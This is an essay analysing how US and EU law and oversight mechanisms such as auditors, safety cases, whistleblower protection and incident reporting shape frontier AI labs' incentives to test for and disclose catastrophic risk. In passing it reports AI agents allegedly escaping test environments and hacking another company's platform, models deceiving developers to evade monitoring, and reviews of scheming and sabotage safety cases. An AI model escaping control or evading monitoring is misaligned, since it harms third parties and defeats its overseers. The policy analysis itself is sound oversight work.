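California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

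The law makes an exception for honest statements, but only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". A court could decide that calling a model safe without testing it was unreasonable, and SB 53 would then punish some failures to test. But the court would need to know how much testing a reasonable lab does, and so far the labs have mostly set that standard themselves. Legislators added the exception while amending the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

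Anthropic's August statement that its research had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" would probably be lawful under this exception, because the company's private central estimate was also below two.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses dangerous abilities, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. The developer can be fined for not following its framework. The threat of a fine makes a process assurance enforceable, but also gives the lab a reason to promise little. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy. A lab with two such documents could put its ambitious promises in one and only those it is sure to keep in the other, although the ban on misleading statements would still cover both.

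New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It includes a similar ban, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write detailed rules, which might eventually specify what counts as an adequate assessment.

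California gives a lab 15 days to report a serious incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the lab discovers the incident or learns facts that would give it reason to believe one has happened. A New York lab therefore can't gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, but neither deadline affects a lab that never noticed anything. Most incidents are reportable only if they cause harm. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, and a lab with poor monitoring would be the least likely to catch this.

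Federal law could override both state laws. DWT notes that President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and that his policy framework calls for federal law to displace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the labs still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. In November, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI but might do so after the Democrats' election victory.

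### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. A lab can break this rule by failing to find out about a danger, even if it has never said its model is safe.

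A code of practice from July 2025 explains how labs can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to test hard enough to bring out what a model can do, with at least the effort they would expect from someone trying to misuse it. They send detailed results to the European Commission but publish at most a summary.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if they were only negligent. It can also fine them for giving it misleading information, and can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Act has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

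### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, whether or not the company knew the claims were false. Since a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn remedy Un-Burn, the FTC has also required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The evidence it expects depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and how much the research would cost.

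This rule comes close to punishing strategic ignorance, because a lab that claims to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests needs a test to support the figure. But the lab can avoid the test by saying only that it takes safety seriously. The penalty is also weak at first, usually just an FTC order to stop. If the company disobeys, the FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large when millions of people have seen the same claim. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and can win only an injunction or the return of what the company took. In 2003 a California appeal court held that they must also prove a claim false, not just show that the company had no evidence for it. Only public officials can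 demand the evidence, so an untested claim is fairly safe from private lawsuits.

### Securities law after Anthropic's offering

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors in such an offering an unusually strong right to sue, because it makes the company liable for a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. Investors can recover losses measured from the offering price. A 1 per cent loss on all the shares in the offering would exceed $810 million, far above the maximum penalty for any one violation of SB 53.

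Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, so they have a personal reason to ask for test results before a company files. Opinions can also mislead investors, and in 2015 the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has not consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a lab that tells investors it believes its safeguards are sufficient may mislead them if it has not tested those safeguards.

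For later statements, investors mostly have to rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter. The SEC can also bring cases based on negligence, as it did against Boeing in 2022. Directors also have to monitor the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is incorporated in Delaware. In 2021, a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's board had made no good-faith effort to oversee aircraft safety. Such claims are hard to win because shareholders must prove that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

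Securities law also rewards companies for warning investors, because investors who were warned have weaker grounds for complaint. Anthropic's filing disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. Ortutay quotes another warning, that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But a company may not describe a problem as only a possibility once it has happened. In 2023, an appeal court let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of user data as only a risk when the company already knew of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

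### The rules compared

| Rule | What it punishes | Must the lab test? | Who enforces it, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A misleading statement, unless honest and reasonable; breaking its own framework | Only as its own framework promises | California's attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A misleading statement; breaking its own framework | Only as its own framework promises | New York's attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
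| EU AI Act | Failure to evaluate; misleading the Commission | Yes | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC Act | A misleading claim, or one without a reasonable basis | Enough to support the claim | FTC; usually an order, then fines for disobeying it |
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct | No | Prosecutors, up to $2,500 per violation; private plaintiffs, injunctions and restitution |
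| Securities Act, section 11 | A false or misleading registration statement | No, but directors and banks need a reasonable investigation as a defence | Investors; losses measured from the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5 | A knowing or reckless falsehood | No | Investors and the SEC; damages and fines |

Under the economic model of testing, Rule 10b-5 should discourage tests, because a lab that is honestly unaware of a risk is not liable. The FTC's rule should encourage a lab to test before it makes a precise claim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act should have mixed effects. They require a lab to keep its promises to test, but they also require it to publish summaries of the assessments in its framework. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test less when they must disclose the results. Confidential reports to officials should deter testing less than published summaries do, since customers and investors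 do not see them.

### A test one month after the share sale

Suppose that a lab tells investors its safeguards are sufficient, and a month later its engineers propose a thorough evaluation costing $10 million. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the safeguards have a one-in-five chance of containing a serious flaw. The evaluation would certainly find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $50 million. Without the evaluation, a flaw has a one-in-four chance of causing a public incident that costs the lab $600 million in lost business. Because the lab has vouched for its safeguards, it loses another $150 million if the flaw becomes public, through either the evaluation or an incident.

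Without the assurance, testing would cost the lab $20 million on average, including repairs, and not testing would cost $30 million. With the assurance, testing would cost 10 + 0.2 × (50 + 150) = $50 million, and not testing would cost 0.05 × (600 + 150) = $37.5 million. The lab would therefore run the test if it had said nothing to investors, but skip it if it had reassured them.

| Situation | Average cost of testing ($ million) | Average cost of not testing ($ million) |
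|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 20 | 30 |
| Assurance already given | 50 | 37.5 |
| Same, with $100 million in damages to investors if the flaw becomes public | 70 | 42.5 |
| Assurance already given, with a 1-in-20 chance of a $600 million fine for not testing | 50 | 67.5 |

Once the lab has filed its statement, holding it strictly liable to investors makes it even less willing to test. It would pay damages whenever the flaw became public, and testing makes that four times as likely. But the same liability would have made testing more attractive before the filing, when the lab could have repaired the flaw without contradicting anything it had said. Testing then would have cost $20 million, compared with $42.5 million for filing without a test. Section 11 should therefore lead labs to test carefully before a share sale and make them more reluctant to test afterwards.

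Even if a lab were sure to pay $1 million for not testing, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, the cost of skipping the test would rise only to $38.5 million. The European fine could reach $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in annual turnover, so testing would be cheaper if the chance of paying that fine were above about 1 in 48.

The example assumes that a bad result always becomes public. If the lab could repair the flaw quietly, with only a one-in-four chance of a leak, testing would cost $27.5 million and the lab would run the test. Investors would then probably never learn that the assurance had been wrong. But the lab could not repeat the assurance until it finished the repair, and executives who knew of a serious undisclosed flaw could not legally sell their shares.

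### Lawsuits that quote the labs' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building AI that improves itself. By the following day, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

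Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings from the labs' leaders and adds that "Defendants are not wrong". It does not accuse the labs of making their products sound too safe. It cites a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also quotes the warning in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

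A company lawyer reading this complaint would have good reason to tell executives to say less in interviews. Researchers might come under pressure too. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He stressed that the risk from current models was low, but a plaintiff could quote his estimate without that qualification.

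Silence would protect the labs only partly, because the complaint also relies on outside experts and on incidents. For example, it alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Better monitoring might have prevented or shortened this incident, but giving fewer interviews would not have. A company selling shares also can't just drop its warnings, because investors could sue over the omission. OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public, so it had less legal reason than Anthropic to keep warning people.

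Labs can also be sued for being too cautious together. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. If the suit succeeds, labs may hesitate to share alarming results with one another, because a joint decision to slow down could look like collusion.

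*Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a smaller case, a judge let customers pursue key claims over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" and dismissed others. The case is about usage rather than safety, and customers can count how much usage they received. Few labs advertise their safeguards in numbers that a customer could check this way.

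Critics have also attacked Anthropic's safety claims without going to court. The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement contrasting the company's "safety" branding with its efforts to build self-improving AI. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the following week. Unlike a court order, the statement cannot force Anthropic to produce its test results.

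### Saying less and testing badly

A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives labs a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exception for honest, reasonable statements weakens this objection, but a cautious company may not want to rely on a court to find its statements reasonable.

A law that made labs stop reassuring people could lead them to test more. In the worked example, the lab ran the evaluation if it had given no assurance, because a bad result would not contradict anything it had said. However, labs might also stop giving useful warnings. SB 53 limits this silence by requiring a large lab to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, but the lab can write that summary in very general terms.

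A duty to test has a different weakness, because a lab may be able to meet it with a shallow evaluation. Suppose the lab in the example could satisfy a regulator with an evaluation that costs $2 million and finds only one flaw in four. The lab's average cost, including repairs and later incidents, would be about $40 million, compared with $50 million for the thorough evaluation. The lab would choose the shallow evaluation and truthfully report that it had tested its safeguards.

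The European code tries to prevent this by requiring tests that bring out a model's full abilities. The fine is large enough to support that requirement, since a thorough evaluation would be cheaper than a shallow one that carried more than about a 1-in-60 chance of the $600 million penalty. But the Commission would have to recognise a shallow evaluation, and the lab knows far more than the Commission does about how hard its staff tried.

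## Ways to separate investigating risk from reassuring the public

A duty to test achieves little if the firm can meet it with a shallow test that its own staff design, run and describe. Several industries have tried to take part of the investigation away from people who depend on the product's reputation. They have given safety staff a different boss, protected workers who report faults, and let outsiders order studies or inspect the evidence. A firm can also word its assurances so that a bad result would contradict less of them.

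### Safety offices outside the product line

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions, so a programme manager who was behind schedule for a launch could no longer waive a rule alone. Such an authority mainly affects how an organisation classifies a risk and whether it acts.

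The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later. They did not appeal, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could have waited on the space station for rescue. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though one flight is weak evidence about who was right. The two officials had put their objection on record without losing their jobs, and Griffin had to defend his decision in public, but an independent office that can only advise cannot stop a launch.

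TEPCO created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office in 2013, outside its nuclear division, and hired a British nuclear safety specialist, John Crofts, to lead it. The office could tell the board about problems that plant managers might prefer to explain away. But TEPCO's *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan Progress Report* (2015) apologised because the company had again failed to be open with the public, leaving radiation measurements from drainage channels at Fukushima Daiichi unpublished for about ten months. The office was responsible for reactor safety rather than press releases, so the lapse isn't evidence that it did its own work badly, but it shows that a company can reform its safety oversight and still withhold bad news.

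At a frontier lab, the equivalent would be a safety office that writes the conclusion about risk in each system card. The board would control the office's budget and leadership, and the communications team could quote the conclusion but not edit it. The office would still be part of the lab, and if its staff own shares, a frightening report could cost them money even if nobody could punish them for writing it.

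### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed how US manufacturers and the FAA classify hazards. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail, and they can be fined for knowingly withholding this information. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the FAA.

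These rules would have made it much harder for Boeing to present MCAS as a small addition to an older system. The law does not rely on someone at the company to decide that a feature is important, which is the step that failed in the earlier process.

The law has been less effective against pressures inside the company. An expert panel it set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference by reorganising the unit of employees who act for the FAA. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers believed about the company's safety culture and what other staff said.

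Congress exempted two versions of the MAX from one of its own deadlines. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, and the two versions were not ready in time. In return for the exemption, Congress required Boeing to add a calculated backup for the angle-of-attack sensors to the MAX fleet. This shows that a firm can negotiate with the body that sets the rules, but the negotiation did not simply favour the company, because the backup is a better safeguard than the MAX had in 2018.

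A similar rule for AI would require a lab to send its regulator the estimates behind its conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. In August 2026, for example, an official would have seen the doubts that Anthropic left out of its public report. The lab could still choose its public wording, but it would have less to gain from reassuring language because the regulator would know the underlying estimates.

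### Compulsory studies and trial registration

Merck's executives worried in 2000 that running a heart trial would suggest they doubted Vioxx. If a regulator orders every firm to run such a trial, doctors can't infer from one firm's trial that it doubts its drug. Compulsory studies therefore remove one reason a firm might choose not to study a risk at all.

The US drug law of 2007 gave the FDA power to order a study of a drug already on sale if there were signs of serious risk. It also made sponsors register most trials in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally publish the results there within a year of finishing. A company can no longer legally hide a trial that turned out badly.

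Diabetes drugs show what compulsory studies can find. In December 2008, after the dispute over Avandia, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not unacceptably increase the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Companies ran large trials that they would otherwise have had little reason to pay for. In one trial, patients on saxagliptin were 27 per cent more likely than patients on a placebo to enter hospital with heart failure. In another, empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and strokes by 38 per cent, which its maker could then advertise. Firms that avoid such studies for fear of bad results may therefore also miss benefits. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the policy, partly because the trials had not shown the increase in heart attacks that it had feared.

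Sponsors have often ignored the duty to publish. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials legally due to report results, 64 per cent had done so, and only 41 per cent on time. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet collected any. The researchers could count the missing results because the trials were registered, but outsiders have no such way to count the studies that a social media company runs and abandons in private.

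Frontier labs could register their safety evaluations in the same way. Before a test, the lab would file a dated record of the question, the number of attempts the model would get and the score that would worry it. The lab could not raise that score after seeing the result, and would have to explain any test it abandoned. But AI tests are much cheaper and faster than drug trials, so a lab could try a test informally and register it only if it expected the model to pass. To prevent this, the register would need to cover informal trials as well, or auditors would need to look at the lab's computing records.

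Compulsory studies can also be too slow. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer ran a heart trial of its rival drug Celebrex with about 24,000 patients, and published the main results more than ten years after the withdrawal. An AI model would be out of use long before then, so a regulator would have to order studies of a whole family of models, or of a danger that successive models share.

### Protected reporting in aviation

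In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misreading the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

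NASA staff remove names from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before entering the reports in a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and sent a report within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have submitted more than two million reports.

The reporting system lets pilots pass on bad news with little harm to themselves or their employer, since readers do not learn which airline was involved. But somebody still has to act on the findings. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records and counted 15,214 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near the same airport. Officials had this data before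 the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because people choose whether to send them. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* warns that organisations that stop reporting near misses may just have fewer people looking for them. A safety office that promises to reduce the number of reports has a reason to discourage reporting.

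A neutral body could collect reports of near misses from AI labs, such as a model that got around a safeguard during testing. Anonymizing the reports would be difficult. In aviation, many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed description of an incident might identify the lab. The body might have to share details only with safety staff at other labs and give the public yearly totals. Participating labs would do better to publicly present a rise in reports as a sign that staff are looking for problems than to promise that the number will fall.

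### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

A reporting system is little use to employees whose own managers are the problem. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

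California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response. But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, and an engineer who notices a danger while training models may not be either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments.

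In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, would bar employers from punishing staff who report security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a serious danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups backing a letter of support. But the bill went to another committee in May 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a proposal in August 2026.

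Even under a good law, retaliation is hard for an employee to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. An outsider cannot tell from these facts who is right, and a colleague with a similar concern may decide not to raise it.

Like Haugen's leak at Facebook, whistleblower protection can discourage testing, because managers may expect bad results to get out. Protection works better when the firm is required to run the study, because the firm can't avoid a leak by skipping it and employees can expose a firm that runs it badly. Protecting internal reports discourages testing less, because the finding can stay inside the firm while someone fixes the fault.

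A communications team that expects staff to speak up has good reason to show them a safety claim before publishing it. If the people who ran the tests would not sign the claim, the lab should change it.

### Auditors with access to internal evidence

Outside auditing is the most ambitious of these proposals because an auditor could check all four points: which studies the firm ran, how it estimated the risk, how it classified the risk and what it did next. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors read labs' private records, interview staff and examine models used only internally. The auditors would publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on without seeing the confidential evidence.

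The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private evidence and covers the whole company instead of one model. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true, for instance because the lab had changed the model.

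METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to testing this separation. Access to private evidence did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with some of the company's conclusions. However, in its review of the February 2026 report on automated research, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private. METR has also acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

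The usual objection to auditors is that the firm pays them and can replace them with someone more lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with 473 polluting plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

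This evidence is unusually strong because it compares similar firms under different rules and did not require a disaster to occur first. It cannot show which change mattered most, since the researchers made the changes together. Auditors can also measure chimney smoke more easily than the danger of an AI model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the lab they audit. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from compulsory audits, so the claim that auditing is needed deserves close scrutiny. Their interests do not affect the Gujarat result.

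Auditors can depend on labs for access as well as money. METR says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see anything private. A lab that disliked one review could refuse the next. Random assignment would remove this threat too, because the lab could no longer choose which auditor to let in.

A lab with an auditor could quote the auditor's conclusion instead of its own. But it might be tempted to announce that it had "passed an audit" without stating the level of assurance, much as a firm with a certified management system might let people think its products are certified.

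### The Nimrod safety case

Several labs and governments favour giving auditors a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to explain why the system is safe, not just list the tests it has passed.

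A well-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe on Nimrod XV230 and the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently finished the safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Nimrod Review, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

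According to a passage of the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the people who wrote the safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that they left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly handled, including the fatal one, and never dealt with the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where that risk lay. He added that few of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod knew that the safety case existed, and that officials signed it off after a slide presentation on a warm afternoon.

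As at NASA, people assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record of flights, not because of anything the ministry had told the public. The review's thirteenth chapter also blames reorganisation and savings targets. Nimrod is therefore not evidence that public assurances corrupt investigation, but it does show what happens when people write an investigation to support a conclusion they have already reached, as a firm has when it has publicly called its product safe.

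In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize frontier AI labs for mostly writing safety cases after a model is finished, to justify releasing it. In aviation, engineers are supposed to start the safety case early enough for it to change the design. The criticism is fair, but AI developers have less control over what they build than aircraft engineers do. Training can produce abilities that nobody planned, so developers cannot gather some of the evidence until they have trained the model.

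### Requiring a written argument against safety

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He also endorsed two safety engineers' advice that such a document should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence did not adopt the new name. However, a British military manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, now covers the pitfalls of the Nimrod case. The new name alone would probably have achieved little, since people can assume a system is safe whatever they call the document.

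Other proposals change how safety cases are written. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, would make writers record the best objections to each claim as they go along. In his example of an insulin pump, the writers claim that they have dealt with every hazard in a list, and then have to argue that the list is incomplete. They find reports of patients who were allergic to the material of earlier pumps, a hazard the list left out. They must answer each objection by disproving it, changing the design, adding evidence or monitoring the pump in use.

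People who have spent months on a product may raise only objections they can answer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) therefore propose in *Safety Cases* that outside experts write a "risk case" against an AI system, so that a regulator could weigh both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection concerns the idea's origin and does not show that using both would work badly.

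*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind said such harm would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. The reviewers wrote three counter-arguments. They also pointed out that great harm can happen without stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

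The review took six people about a day a week for three months. That costs little compared with training a frontier model, but it is longer than the few weeks a lab may allow between finishing a model and releasing it. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decision or had published it as research.

A written argument against safety also creates a legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use it against the firm. It may do more damage if the firm has already told the public that the product is safe, because it contradicts that assurance. A firm could respond by putting the document under its lawyers' control, as Meta's employees say happened to sensitive research, or by writing weak objections. Publishing the objections with the assurance largely avoids this problem, because a later finding would then confirm something the firm had already said.

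There is little evidence on how much these methods improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, concede that few studies have measured what safety cases achieve. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with a planted fault, ask only one group to argue that the system is dangerous, and compare how often each group finds the fault.

### Rewriting an assurance

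In Hawkins's example, the claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and each part of that phrase has to be defined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists the scope of the claim as one of the four essential components of a safety case. Labs could also define the terms and scope of the safety claims they make to the public.

Suppose a lab says: "Our assistant is safe and cannot help anyone build a biological weapon." One success by anyone, at any time and by any method, would contradict this. A bounded version might read as follows, with invented details:

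| What the statement gives | Wording |
|---|---|
| The use | "When people use our assistant through our own app, with its safeguards on, we think it is unlikely to give a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon." |
| The tests and the date | "In October 2026, 20 outside testers made 400 attempts to get such instructions. None succeeded." |
| The remaining doubt | "We did not test what experts could do with it, or what could happen if someone stole the model. A more persistent attacker might succeed." |
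| The result that would change it | "If anyone gets working instructions in a later test, we will restrict the assistant and announce it. This statement expires on 30 April 2027, or when we change the model." |

The mention of persistence matters. If none of 400 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one success. Readers can work out this possibility from the second statement but not from the first.

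Fewer findings conflict with the bounded version. A study of what experts can do might produce alarming results, but these would not contradict the lab's statement that it had not tested this. If a later test succeeds, the lab keeps its promise by announcing the result, whereas the first lab would have to admit that it was wrong.

The lab that had reassured its investors skipped a thorough evaluation because contradicting itself would have cost $150 million, which made testing $12.5 million more expensive on average than not testing. If a bounded claim reduced the cost of contradiction to $50 million, testing would cost an average of $30 million and not testing $32.5 million, so the lab would run the evaluation. It would also do so whenever contradicting itself cost less than about $67 million.

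The expiry date helps differently, because a lab that does not test again has to let the statement lapse, and customers may notice. If the lapse would cost the lab $15 million in sales, testing would be cheaper in this example, even with the full $150 million at stake.

A lab could still abuse this wording by naming a result that its tests would almost never produce, or by limiting the claim to a use that hardly anyone cares about. Outside review can help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed both Anthropic's claim, which was limited to two named models and future models within a stated scope, and the evidence for it. A reviewer of the invented statement above should ask why the lab tested only beginners.

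### Whether anyone would read it

The best evidence suggests that people's reaction to a firm's doubts depends on how the firm expresses them, which matters because communications staff may object that mentioning doubt will frighten people. In five experiments published in 2020 with 5,780 participants, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues told people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a range of numbers reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. People may react more strongly to doubts about a weapon, because an error there could kill someone. But the result favours saying "none of 400 attempts" over saying "no system is perfectly safe".

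The objection that people won't read the statement is harder to answer. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent missed this. Few users would study a table about testing, and a newspaper might shorten it to "lab says its AI is safe".

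Regulators, insurers, investors and rival labs would read a carefully qualified safety statement, and their reactions account for much of the harm to a firm when a finding contradicts its assurances. But the public matters too. If most people take away only the message that the assistant is safe, as TEPCO's visitors did about its plants, they will feel misled by a bad finding, even if the small print lists the limits. The most important limits therefore belong in the headline and in the chief executive's interviews. One careless remark that the assistant is "completely safe" would undo most of the careful statement's benefit.
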